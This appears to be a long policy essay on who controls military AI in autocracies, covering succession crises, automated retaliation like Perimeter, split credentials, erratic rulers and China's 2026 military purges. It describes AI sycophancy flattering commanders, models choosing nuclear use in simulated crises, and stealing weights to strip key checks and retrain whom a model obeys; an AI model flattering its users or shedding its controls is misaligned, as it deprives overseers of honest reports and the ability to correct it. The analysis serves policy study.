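Tertrais concludes that a nuclear device could plausibly fall into unauthorised hands, and that rivals for power may fight over a device even if nobody can use it as a weapon. He thinks such a crisis is more likely in a state with a new programme and simple safeguards than in an established nuclear power. He also warns that complicated command arrangements can leave people unsure whom to obey, as at Reggan, and that the outcome may then depend on a few individuals. Control of the weapons may also bring power at home,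 as it did for the civilian president in France and the army in Pakistan.

All of this could apply to AI. States' first military AI systems will also be new, with safeguards untested in a crisis. A half-finished model that could not run a war might still be worth capturing, because the claimant who held it would look like the next ruler.

But the cases are weak evidence about how often control would fail. Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, points out that for most of them nobody knows in detail how close the state came to losing its weapons, or who was trying to get them. Sokolski adds that the cases offer few specific recommendations because the circumstances were so unusual. Pauly and Sagan suggest asking whether good design or good luck prevented disaster, and whether anyone fixed the fault afterwards. In Algeria it was largely luck. China and Russia changed their arrangements afterwards, which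 is some reason to think the same failure is less likely there today.

### Orders for acting without a leader

A ruler who fears a sudden attack can decide in advance what his forces should do if he is dead or out of contact. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system for this, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If it didn't, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker.

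Perimeter left the final decision to a person, though a fairly junior one. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, explain that Perimeter was meant to give Soviet leaders more time to think, since they would know that retaliation would follow even if they died. But it could also make it easier to start a nuclear war by accident. Russian officials described the system as combat ready in 2011 and as improved in 2018.

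North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces orders a nuclear strike "automatically" and immediately if a hostile attack endangers the system that commands those forces. Even a non-nuclear attack could meet this condition while Kim Jong Un is still alive. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would follow a standing order. The vagueness may be deliberate, since an enemy who can't tell what would set off the strike may be more careful. It is also dangerous, because a frightened officer might decide that a cyberattack or a failed radio link met the condition.

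Both rules are for a foreign attack, and neither clearly covers a leader's heart attack or a palace coup. An AI with similar orders would need to tell these three apart, perhaps within minutes and while several people gave it false information. A plotter who killed the leader would have a strong reason to blame a foreign power.

A ruler might still want such a system, because threatening to use it could work. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. They found some evidence that a nuclear threat was more believable or more effective if a machine would carry it out, but the results were inconsistent across their three studies. The public, though not the politicians, also thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely. Because the crisis was imaginary, these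 answers are weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave in a real one. They do suggest why a ruler might boast about having such a system, even if it would be wiser not to build one.

### Splitting the keys

A state can reduce the risk that one person captures its AI by dividing control of the credentials. Suppose that a single digital key is enough to command or retrain the AI, and that the chance of someone capturing it in any year is 2 per cent. The state could instead give keys to five people and require any three. If each key has a 2 per cent chance of capture and the captures are independent, the chance that someone gets at least three in a year is:

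10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078

That is about 0.008 per cent, or one chance in 13,000. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four.

Requiring all five keys would make capture even less likely, but it would also make the AI hard to use. If each holder had a 10 per cent chance of being dead or unreachable in a crisis, at least one would be missing about 41 per cent of the time. If any three keys were enough, too few holders would be available less than 1 per cent of the time. Nuclear planners have a similar problem, because they want weapons that always work when the right person gives the order and never work otherwise.

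The figure of 0.008 per cent depends heavily on the holders acting independently. Suppose three of the five owe their careers to the same patron and would give him their keys if he asked. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that he tries to take over, the chance of capture rises to just over 1 per cent, about 130 times as high.

The 1991 coup was a failure of this kind. Sokov writes that the chairman of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff could together take control of nuclear forces away from the president. Gorbachev had appointed all three, but that did not protect him. An analyst should therefore check who appointed the keyholders, and also find out who guards them, who runs their telephones and what happens to a key when its holder dies. If the leader's office issues the replacement, it could gain a majority of the keys after a few holders die.

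### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Several factions can hold the same AI model at once, because copying it leaves the original in place and deleting one copy doesn't affect the rest. Only one faction at a time can hold a warhead, and de Gaulle could keep the device at Reggan from all of them by exploding it. After the Soviet Union broke up, officers in charge of some nuclear weapons in Ukraine swore loyalty to the new state, which had the weapons but not the codes to arm them. Ukraine eventually sent the weapons to Russia, but if they had been software, it could have kept copies.

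Someone who stole an AI model could also try to retrain it to change whom it obeys, whereas someone who stole a warhead would have to get past its locks. Splitting the keys protects the official copy only as long as nobody can take the weights, remove the key check and run the model on other computers. Retraining might take days or damage the model, so control of the AI could be quite different in the second week after a leader's death than in the first.

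Some of the differences make AI easier to control. A warhead can sit in a tunnel for years and still work, whereas an AI needs power, computers and a steady supply of data. A faction with a stolen copy but no links to the satellites and drones might have little more than a source of good advice. Another difference makes AI harder to control. A state can lock its warheads in a mountain during a political crisis, as China did, and lose little until it needs them, but if it locked away an AI that runs its air defences every day, it would lose the use of it immediately.

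Unlike a nuclear explosion, which everyone would notice, an AI could secretly help one claimant to power for weeks by reading his rivals' messages or planning their arrests.

### What a rival can do

A rival may be tempted to kill the leader, especially if it believes that his AI will then stop. Suppose the island's analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that killing him would start a war, because either the AI had orders to retaliate or his successor would choose to. They put the chance of an attack under this leader at 10 per cent over ten years. Killing him would therefore replace a 10 per cent risk over a decade with a 30 per cent risk this week. But if landing craft began to move and the analysts raised their estimate of an attack to 60 per cent, killing him would carry the lower risk of war.

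The calculation would also be least reliable then. The 30 per cent figure depends on secret orders that perhaps a dozen people have read, and the 60 per cent figure on signs that might mean only an exercise. The leader can make the same calculation, so he may order his AI to retaliate if he dies, and then an accident could start the war that both sides feared. Killing him makes sense only if a government is almost certain of an attack and has good evidence that the AI would stop, and both will hardly ever be true.

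Waiting is usually better. The crises of 1961 and 1991 each lasted about three days and did not need foreign forces to end them. Waiting is also risky, because a claimant may use the time to copy or retrain the AI. Meanwhile, a neighbour can reduce its own risk by putting its defences on alert and keeping its aircraft and ships away from the border, where an automated system might mistake them for an attack.

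An adversary can also issue a warning. The most useful message is probably that it isn't attacking, did not kill the leader, and will hold responsible anyone who uses the AI against it. A public broadcast would reach every claimant without recognising any of them as the ruler. But officials may not pass a message on, even in calmer times. In January 1995, Norway told Russia's foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the officers on duty, and the launch activated Russia's nuclear command devices.

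Helping the lawful successor works best when there clearly is one. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to America's short-range nuclear weapons, mainly to help Soviet leaders gather their own weapons in Russia. After the Soviet Union broke up, Washington pressed every new state except Russia to give up nuclear weapons, and Sokov credits this pressure with much of the success. To help a successor keep control of a state's AI, a foreign government could recognise the successor quickly, refuse to deal with anyone else who had a copy, and share what it knew about stolen credentials.

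Technical help is easier to arrange before a crisis than during one, because a new ruler would be unwise to let a rival's engineers near his military AI. The United States reportedly provided Pakistan with about $100 million in nuclear security help in the years after 2001, which gave the two sides time to work out what the Americans could see. A rival that wants any influence over who inherits an AI would have to start while the old leader was still healthy, and he might well see its interest in his succession as a threat.

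## Whether a single leader would use his AI erratically

Even when a leader is healthy and firmly in control, his neighbours may fear that he will do something foolish with an AI that never argues. The fear is partly justified. One-man rule tends to distort the information that a ruler's AI would work from, and obedient machines would replace people who have sometimes slowed leaders down. But no state has yet had a leader who personally commanded such an AI, and it could make him steadier in some ways.

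### What counts as erratic

An action is erratic if a well-informed rival could not have predicted it from the state's known interests. A ruler who masses troops for months and then invades a province he has always claimed is dangerous but not erratic. Weeks found that unchecked leaders start more disputes, but this doesn't settle whether they are more erratic, because her data don't measure how much each dispute surprised the other side.

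A rival can test for erratic behaviour if its analysts make forecasts in advance. Each January, they could list 20 actions that would make little sense given the state's interests, and give each a 5 per cent chance of happening that year. On average, one of the 20 should happen. If the actions are independent, the chance of five or more happening is about 1 in 400. If that many do happen, either the state is behaving erratically or the analysts have misunderstood its interests.

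A second list, based on the ruler's personal interests, would help them decide. A ruler who provokes a crisis just before a party congress may be harming his country to keep his job. That would surprise analysts who had studied only the country, but not those who had studied the ruler. Actions that neither group expected are the hardest to prepare for.

A ruler may surprise his rivals because he believes something false, because he acts before anyone can slow him down, or because he wants to be unpredictable.

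### Bad information

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI is more likely to feed autocrats their own assumptions than to tell them what is going on in their country without the risks of elections or a free press, as they might hope. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties help the government find out, however imperfectly, whether its policies are working. An autocrat who silences them depends on officials with careers to protect. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, officials in Wuhan kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over.

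Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, can make this worse. The people who build a system choose its data and its goal, and in an autocracy they do so with the leader's beliefs in mind. If they train a system to find dissidents from past arrest records, it will flag groups that the police already distrusted. The police then arrest more people from those groups, and the new arrests seem to prove the system right. Hardly anyone in an autocracy can safely object, whereas the people affected in a democracy can protest with some chance of success. Farrell and his co-authors fear that AI could similarly strengthen nationalist factions that want to conquer territory.

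Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims". The historian Yuval Harari had argued the opposite, that AI could turn an autocrat's wish to gather all information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. Neither side had tested its claim, but Farrell describes a test by Eddie Yang, a doctoral student. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, to test a model that a Chinese company used to spot politically sensitive posts. Because Weibo's users censored themselves, their posts were a poor guide to what people might say in a crisis. Training the model on more of these posts barely improved it, but training it on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

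Yang studied censorship, but his result suggests where a military AI might go wrong. A ruler can learn about his enemies from satellite pictures and foreign newspapers, which his own officials don't produce. But most of what he knows about his own army comes from officers whose careers depend on what they report.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, draws a related distinction between AI systems that rely on human reports and those that rely on sensors. A planning system reads readiness assessments, supply figures and personnel records, so any lies in them distort its plans. A system that tracks submarines or identifies vehicles in photographs works mainly from sensor data, so an inflated readiness report hardly affects it, though an enemy can still try to fool the sensors. A ruler who had both might know exactly where the enemy's ships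 were but be badly wrong about whether his own could sail. He could then start a war he should have avoided, even though his strikes would probably hit their targets.

More reports would not correct the exaggeration. Suppose that 65 per cent of an army's vehicles work, and that each of five levels of command raises the figure by a twentieth before passing it up. Headquarters then receives a figure of about 83 per cent (65 × 1.05⁵). If reports from different units also vary at random by about 10 points, averaging 100 of them cuts the random error to about 1 point (10/√100) but leaves the 18-point exaggeration. The AI would report 83 per cent, give or take 2, and the ruler would trust this false figure more than he would have trusted a single report.

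Purges give officers a strong reason to exaggerate. Xi Jinping has removed dozens of senior officers since 2023, including most of the Central Military Commission. To see whether the Chinese military's own writers recognized how such exaggeration could affect its AI, Lim searched about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the PLA Daily, the commission's newspaper. The number of articles linking AI to data quality rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article that linked the fear a purge creates to false data in military AI.

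Lim suggests that the paper's writers may not have noticed the connection, or may be unable to print it. The second explanation seems more likely, since the commission's own disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn officers not to fake their readiness for war or invent training results. Lim argues that even a taboo does harm, because an army can't debate a problem in its press if nobody may name it there. But the army could still discuss the problem in secret, and a keyword search may miss a writer who hints at it. His study is good evidence of the taboo but weaker evidence that China's military AI runs on false data, because he had no way to examine that data.

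An AI with accurate data could still mislead a ruler by flattering him. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is plainly wrong, sycophancy. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that an article in the PLA Daily called it a "severe threat" that could confirm choices commanders had already made and hide the alternatives. The article attributed the problem partly to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the answers people liked. People often like agreement. In a one-man regime, the officer who rates the answers may also be afraid to reward one that contradicts the leader, so the developers could train the model to flatter him without meaning to.

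The problem may get worse the longer a ruler stays in power. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a theoretical model in which repression makes a dictator safer for now but means he would lose more if he fell. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, and his decisions get worse. The same would apply to his choice of AI engineers, so the advice he got from AI could get worse even as the technology improved.

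### Orders given in anger

A well-informed leader can still give a terrible order in a bad mood, and officials have sometimes tried to wait for the mood to pass. In 1969, Richard Nixon ordered an operation with nuclear-armed bombers. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, stalled by making excuses about exercises and readiness, hoping Nixon would forget. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016) recounts that Nixon persisted, and that one of the bombers then nearly had an accident.

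A better-known story is from August 1974, in Nixon's last days in office, when he was drinking heavily and his aides feared he was becoming unstable. James Schlesinger, his defence secretary, reportedly told the military to bring any emergency order, especially a nuclear one, to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. He had no legal authority to do this. Hot Air's *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* (2021) explains that a US president needs nobody's consent to launch a nuclear strike, and that it is hard to see how else a command system could respond almost instantly.

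Historians disagree about whether Schlesinger did it. The US Department of Defense's official history credits him with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story came from Schlesinger himself and that no document or other official supports it. The messages sent to commanders that week were routine, and one general who received them found them insulting. As TIME recounts, The New York Times published a version of the story later that month, citing a senior Pentagon official. That official could have been Schlesinger, so the report may not be independent confirmation.

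Whether or not the story is true, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, seems to have used it as a model. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, he told senior officers to consult him first if they received an order to attack, and had each of them agree aloud. The Japan Times (2021) takes this account from *Peril*, by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. Coffee or Die quotes a passage in which the book calls what Milley did "pulling a Schlesinger".

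Woodward and Costa also report that Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. Before the first call, American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, partly because of military exercises in the South China Sea and Trump's hostile language about it. Milley told Li that the American government was stable and was not going to attack. He later told the Senate that he was certain Trump had never intended to attack.

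If that is right, Beijing was afraid of an attack that nobody was planning. A leader's reputation can therefore be dangerous even if he never acts erratically, because a rival that expects a sudden attack may put its forces on alert or strike first. Li had some reason to believe Milley, who would probably have known about preparations for an attack. If the forces had been machines that obeyed only the president, Milley might not have known about any preparations, and Li would have had much less reason to believe him.

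Direct obedience would also shorten the time in which a leader can change his mind. Suppose a leader would withdraw half of the orders he gives in anger within six hours, half of the rest within the next six, and so on. If his officers take 24 hours to prepare an attack, he will still want it in about 6 per cent of cases. If machines start the attack within 10 minutes, he will still want it in 98 per cent of cases. These figures are invented and apply only to anger. Delay does little to stop a leader who has made up his mind, as Laird discovered.

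Engineers could build a delay into the AI. It might wait 12 hours before launching any attack that wasn't retaliation, and then ask the leader to confirm the order. On the same invented figures, this would stop three-quarters of his angry orders. He could have the rule removed, but if the retraining took two days, he would usually calm down before it finished. A leader might accept such a rule because it would also protect him against forged orders. His neighbours would find it much harder to confirm that the rule existed.

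A state that thinks it is under attack has no time for such a delay. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the time traditionally available to check a warning of a nuclear strike and choose a response at 15 to 30 minutes. Weapons that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences could cut that to less than 10 minutes. People in a hurry tend to fix on the first idea they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, and there was time to drop them. A politburo with eight minutes would have hardly more time to deliberate than a dictator would. So whether the AI answers to one leader or a group probably makes less difference to impulsive retaliation than to impulsive attacks.

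### Unpredictability on purpose

A leader may also want to seem erratic. Nixon hoped to frighten North Vietnam into peace talks by spreading word that he was obsessed with communism, had his hand on the nuclear button and could not be restrained when angry. He called this the madman theory. Latham (2026) writes in *Trump’s erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* that the White House again seems to regard unpredictability as an asset.

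Few people believe that a sane leader would start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, so a threat to do so carries little weight. But if they think he might be mad, even a small chance that he means it can make the threat effective. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked out this argument in 1959, imagined a blackmailer who seemed at least 1 per cent likely to do anything.

The difficulty is that the target also has to believe that giving in will buy peace. Let p be the chance that the leader attacks if the target refuses his demand, and q the chance that he attacks even if it gives in. If war would cost the target W and giving in would cost it c, it should give in only when:

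(p − q) × W > c

The table uses invented numbers, with W at 1,000 and c at 5.

| How the target sees the leader | p | q | (p − q) × W | Should it give in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Fanatical about this issue only | 0.020 | 0.001 | 19 | Yes |
| Fanatical about everything | 0.020 | 0.018 | 2 | No |

If a leader seems dangerous no matter what his target does, the target has little reason to make concessions. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion. She sorts perceived madness into four types, according to whether a leader seems to have extreme aims or to ignore consequences, and whether he seems to do so on one issue or on all of them. She argues that extreme aims on a single issue help most in bargaining. Her example is Adolf Hitler in 1938, whom other governments at first thought fanatical only about uniting Germans.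 Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, a mainly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, and learned within six months that they had misjudged him. Her other cases are Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Qaddafi. The four cases illustrate her theory without proving it, and she notes that other factors affected each outcome.

In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) also ran the first statistical test across many leaders, measuring their reputations for madness from news reports. She found that such a reputation harmed general deterrence, meaning a state's ability to discourage challenges before any crisis begins. During a crisis, it sometimes did harm and may have helped under certain conditions. Her analysis suggests that the harm arises because nobody trusts a madman to keep a bargain, the problem given in the table. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*,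 is a little more favourable to the theory. In five survey experiments, he found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but did him significant harm at home.

An obedient AI would probably make a madman's threats more believable, since no officer could refuse to carry them out. But it would also make his promises less believable, because nobody could stop him from attacking after the target gave in. In the formula, p and q would both rise, so he might gain nothing. The political damage at home that Schwartz found would matter most to a leader who needs votes or the support of a party. A personal ruler with loyal machines would risk less by seeming mad, and might try it even if it rarely works.

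### Why AI might steady a ruler

A ruler could use an honest AI to check what his officers tell him. If they claimed that 83 per cent of the army's vehicles worked, it could check that figure against fuel deliveries, orders for spare parts and engine readings. It would have no career to protect, and it could give him bad news in private. This would answer much of Farrell's and Lim's arguments, but only if the ruler wanted the truth and his engineers dared to build an AI that told it. Honest advice also isn't always cautious. AI Frontiers cites a study from King's College London in which language models running simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time.

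Autocrats may also be reluctant to let machines make important decisions. AI Frontiers argues that they are even less willing to do so than elected leaders, and notes that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a Chinese nuclear launch. Lim counted 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018 insisting that a human commander makes the final decision, and 153 in 2025. This is some reassurance that a software fault won't start a war, but if the ruler decides everything himself, his beliefs and moods matter more.

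Xi Jinping's record is evidence that a powerful leader can be cautious. Wuthnow (2026), in *The Danger in the Middle*, notes that Xi has used his forces aggressively in regional disputes but has tried to avoid killing anyone, and has been less brash than Vladimir Putin. But Wuthnow expects the risk of war over Taiwan to be greatest from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. By then Xi should have more capable commanders, but they will have less power to object if he becomes too optimistic about a war. Some may be too frightened to give him bad news, so Wuthnow wants foreign leaders to warn Xi directly. It would be safer to do this in person than by letter if an AI that flatters Xi summarised his correspondence, because it might soften the warning.

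### Evidence that would separate these views

The direction of an AI's mistakes would show whether it was correcting the ruler or flattering him. An honest adviser should be too optimistic about the ruler's plans roughly as often as it is too pessimistic. If a defector brought out ten of the AI's wrong forecasts and nine were too optimistic, an unbiased adviser would have had about a 1 per cent chance (11/1,024) of producing a result at least that lopsided. But the defector would have to bring every forecast he could find, not just the embarrassing ones.

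Outsiders will seldom get such records, but they can look for clues that are easier to find. Contracts for software that reads data directly from engines and fuel pumps would suggest that a ruler wants to avoid relying on his officers' reports. Researchers can also ask a civilian model from the same developer the same question several times, claiming a different opinion each time, and count how often its answer changes to match, though the military version may behave differently. The best public sign would be a ruler postponing a favourite plan after a military exercise went badly and not punishing whoever reported it.

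Timing may help distinguish anger from strategy. If a leader is acting on impulse, his forces should move soon after an insult or a setback, and he may reverse the order a day or two later. If he is using unpredictability as a tactic, his surprises should come mostly before and during negotiations and stop once he gets what he wants. He may also reassure his allies in private. A leader can do both, and may later claim that an outburst was a tactic.

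A rival's best response depends on why the ruler seems erratic. If he is misinformed, the rival can try to correct him with evidence that his officers can't filter, such as a public demonstration of a weapon he thinks doesn't work. An impulsive ruler might take that demonstration as an insult, so with him it is better to avoid public humiliation and play for time. A ruler who is only pretending to be mad will probably continue for as long as other states reward him for it.

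## An AI that answers to a ruling party

A leader's anger or false beliefs would do less damage if his state's AI needed approval from a party's top committee before acting. A rival might therefore prefer to face an AI that answers to a party. But a party can sustain a hostile plan longer than one man can, and its leader may take over its AI without changing the official rules. China is the most important case, and by December 2026 Xi Jinping had probably gained that kind of informal control over its armed forces.

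### Why a party might reassure a rival

Suppose a politburo has seven members and its AI will not plan an attack unless four of them agree. A general secretary who wants a blockade because a foreign president insulted him must then persuade three colleagues who don't share his anger. The members may also get their information from different ministries, which makes it more likely that one of them knows a report is false, though this helps only if that member dares to say so.

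The party's members also have positions, families and sometimes fortunes to lose in a failed war. Weeks uses this to explain why party regimes started no more disputes than comparable democracies.

Succession can also be more orderly. If the credentials for an AI belong to a post, they pass to whoever holds it next, and a party's regular meetings give foreigners some idea of when that will happen. China's Communist Party holds a national congress every five years, and the next is due in the second half of 2027, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* This timetable reassures foreigners only a little, though, because many observers expect Xi to start a fourth term at that congress.

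### Why it might not

A party's aims can outlive all its present leaders. The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan under every leader since it took power in 1949. Suppose that a personal ruler has a 10 per cent chance of attacking an island in the next ten years, but his successors care less about it and the chance falls to 2 per cent in each later decade. A party has a 5 per cent chance in every decade. Over ten years the party is half as likely to attack, but over 40 years the risk is about 19 per cent from the party (1 − 0.95⁴) and 15 per cent from the ruler and his successors (1 − 0.9 × 0.98³). These numbers are invented, and the 40-year result would reverse if the ruler's successors wanted the island as much as he did. On these assumptions, an island could reasonably fear the ruler more when buying missiles with a ten-year life, and the party more when choosing a permanent alliance.

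A party may also equate its own survival with the state's. It would then regard a threat to its rule as an attack on the country, even if the threat came only from a neighbour sheltering exiles or broadcasting uncensored news. An AI trained to protect such a party might treat that neighbour as an enemy, whereas a government that expected to eventually lose an election would not.

Patience makes a hostile plan harder to spot, because preparations spread over 20 years look much like ordinary modernisation. It can also postpone a war, because a party that expects to be in power in 2060 has less reason to risk one in 2030 than a 75-year-old ruler who wants to see the victory himself.

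### How the party commands the Chinese army

China's army, the PLA, belongs to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state. In the podcast discussion *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* (Culver, Czin and Hass, 2026), the former CIA analyst John Culver calls it the party's "armed wing". Official doctrine gives the party absolute leadership over the army. A writer in PLA Daily (2021) urged party organisations to extend this leadership to every officer and soldier, and to obey the party's central leadership, the Central Military Commission and Chairman Xi. In November 2026, General Zhang Shengmin, the commission's vice-chairman, told the whole army to obey the same three, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported.

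This formula does not settle which of the three comes first if they disagree. Officers can tolerate this ambiguity because the three almost never disagree in public. But the developers of a military AI would have to decide what it should do if Xi ordered one thing and the Politburo another, or else build it to obey whoever had the credentials.

On paper, the party's leadership is collective. A Central Committee of 205 full members chooses a Politburo of about two dozen people, and Outlook India's *China's Politburo Explained* describes the seven-member Standing Committee as the highest decision-making body. The party's Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, and a state commission has the same name and, in practice, the same members.

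Political commissars bring the party's authority into each unit. A large unit has both a commander and a commissar, usually of equal rank, and both sit on the party committee that makes the unit's important decisions. Zhang Shengmin worked as a commissar for decades before he began investigating corruption, according to Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026), a Vietnamese article that draws on The New York Times. An AI under party control might need approval from both officers before it planned a strike, or might alert the commissar when the commander ignored its advice. A foreign analyst who obtained the user manual could check whether the commissar had a login. A login would be good evidence that the party controls the unit, but not of who controls the party.

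The chairman responsibility system gives the final say to the commission's chairman, who is also the party's general secretary. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, explains that Xi has used it to claim the right to make all military decisions. Many analysts had assumed that the party and army had a tacit bargain, in which the army stayed loyal and the party left it some freedom in military matters. Saunders writes, though, that in practice Xi continued to respect many of the army's institutional interests. ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability* describes the system as Xi's means of personally commanding the army.

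Xi can't run an army alone. Deng (2026), in *Xi Can Never Trust His Own Military*, argues that the system has a built-in contradiction, because the chairman has to rely on vice-chairmen with military expertise, who can then build their own networks. An AI that sorted reports and passed Xi's orders straight to the units might reduce this dependence, though he would still have to trust the people who ran it.

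### The purge of 2026

On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced that it was investigating two of the commission's members. Zhang Youxia was its senior vice-chairman and had long seemed to be Xi's closest ally in the army, and Liu Zhenli ran its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. China Daily (2026) reported that a ministry spokesman attributed the decision to the Central Committee. The next day, the PLA Daily accused the two men in an editorial of having "seriously trampled upon" the chairman responsibility system, in the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. It also accused them of worsening problems that affected the party's absolute leadership over the army.

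ISDP notes that the wording was harsher than in earlier cases against members of the commission. It was also vague, and China Leadership Monitor points out that the editorial writers gave no specific charges.

The two men lost their seats on the state commission in late August, and the party expelled them on 21 September. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reports that the official charges included forming factions, disloyalty to the party and corruption involving very large sums. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the Politburo approved the Central Military Commission's reports on the two cases. The procedure was collective, but the reports came from a commission with only two remaining members, including Xi.

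| Member in October 2022 | Post | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Expelled from the party in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Dismissed in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Member, later defence minister | Removed in 2023 |
| Liu Zhenli | Member, chief of the Joint Staff Department | Expelled from the party in September 2026 |
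| Miao Hua | Member, head of political work | Dismissed in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Member, head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

In August, Lim wrote that Xi could refill the commission at a single full meeting of the Central Committee. The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October but did not fill the commission's five empty seats. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that it did elect Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told Mint that nobody had joined the Politburo between congresses since 1994. The meeting also confirmed a record 33 expulsions, according to CNA's *China ruling party says it 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled*, and only 162 of the 205 full members attended.

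The Central Military Commission still had two members on 3 December, when UDN's *共軍反腐持續…軍委5人落馬剩習近平、張升民 選人用人要求對黨忠誠* reported the commission's new rules for selecting officers. The rules favour people who are "loyal to the party", clean and good at their jobs. Xi has started to rebuild lower down. AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026) reports that in July he promoted two officers to general and put one in charge of fighting corruption in the army. But CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that in August many other senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the army's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

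Outsiders disagree about why Xi removed the two generals. The Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* argues from later PLA Daily articles that Zhang Youxia disagreed with Xi about how to develop the army. Culver thinks Xi mainly wants an army that will never put its own interests above the party's, as Egypt's army did during the Arab Spring. His fellow analyst Jonathan Czin puts more weight on Xi's wish for an army able to fight the United States. These motives are compatible, and Culver advises humility about all of them.

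The commission's empty seats matter more to an analyst of AI than the motive. Lim suggests that Xi may accept some damage to the army in exchange for political loyalty, or that he may see the commission as increasingly ceremonial because orders now run through him and his personal staff. If the second explanation is right, the credentials for the army's most important AI systems may well be in Xi's own office, even if a manual lists the commission as their holder.

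### What Chinese military writers say about AI

Mayer (2025) reports in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, ties military AI to the party's absolute leadership. The textbook presents AI more as a way to speed up central decisions than as a way to let junior officers act on their own. Mayer infers that the party may filter the AI's training data for political reliability, and that in wartime the systems may protect the regime as well as pursue military goals. Both inferences are plausible, but they are guesses about how engineers would apply a general principle.

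Lim provides more systematic evidence from about 57,000 PLA Daily articles, which he selected with Chinese keywords from a collection of more than 145,000. He searched the full text for phrases that gave a commander the final decision or the responsibility for it, and found that the number of articles insisting on a human commander's authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Their writers typically argue that only a human can bear the responsibility for war.

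About two-thirds of this increase comes from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. The number of articles that mentioned AI, or closely related subjects such as unmanned systems, rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years. If the share affirming the commander's authority had stayed at 4.7 per cent, there would have been about 117 such articles in 2025, but the share rose to 6.1 per cent. Lim is therefore right that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message, though the message has not become much more prominent either.

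Lim also found that arguments about operations, such as the needs of the battlefield and the chain of command, outnumbered arguments about party control by well over 20 to one. He warns against reading too much into this. An officer who defends the commander's role in purely military terms may also be defending his profession against political interference, or he may take party control so much for granted that he doesn't mention it.

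Because the newspaper prints nothing without official approval, Lim's counts are good evidence of what the army's leadership has been willing to print for eight years but poor evidence of what officers believe. Most importantly, the articles put the commander in charge of the machine but don't establish whom the commander answers to. A general who decides everything himself may be carrying out the party's wishes or only Xi's.

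PLA Daily does print arguments for relying less on officers, though it seldom suggests taking away their formal authority. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 of the newspaper's articles on military theory from 2023, of which 132 dealt with military AI. Many writers discussed the dangers of AI, and some expected humans to stay in charge for the foreseeable future. Others described three stages in which AI would first help commanders, then draft whole plans and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. One argued that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. An earlier article in PLA Daily (2021) complained that decisions based only on a commander's experience had come to look slow.

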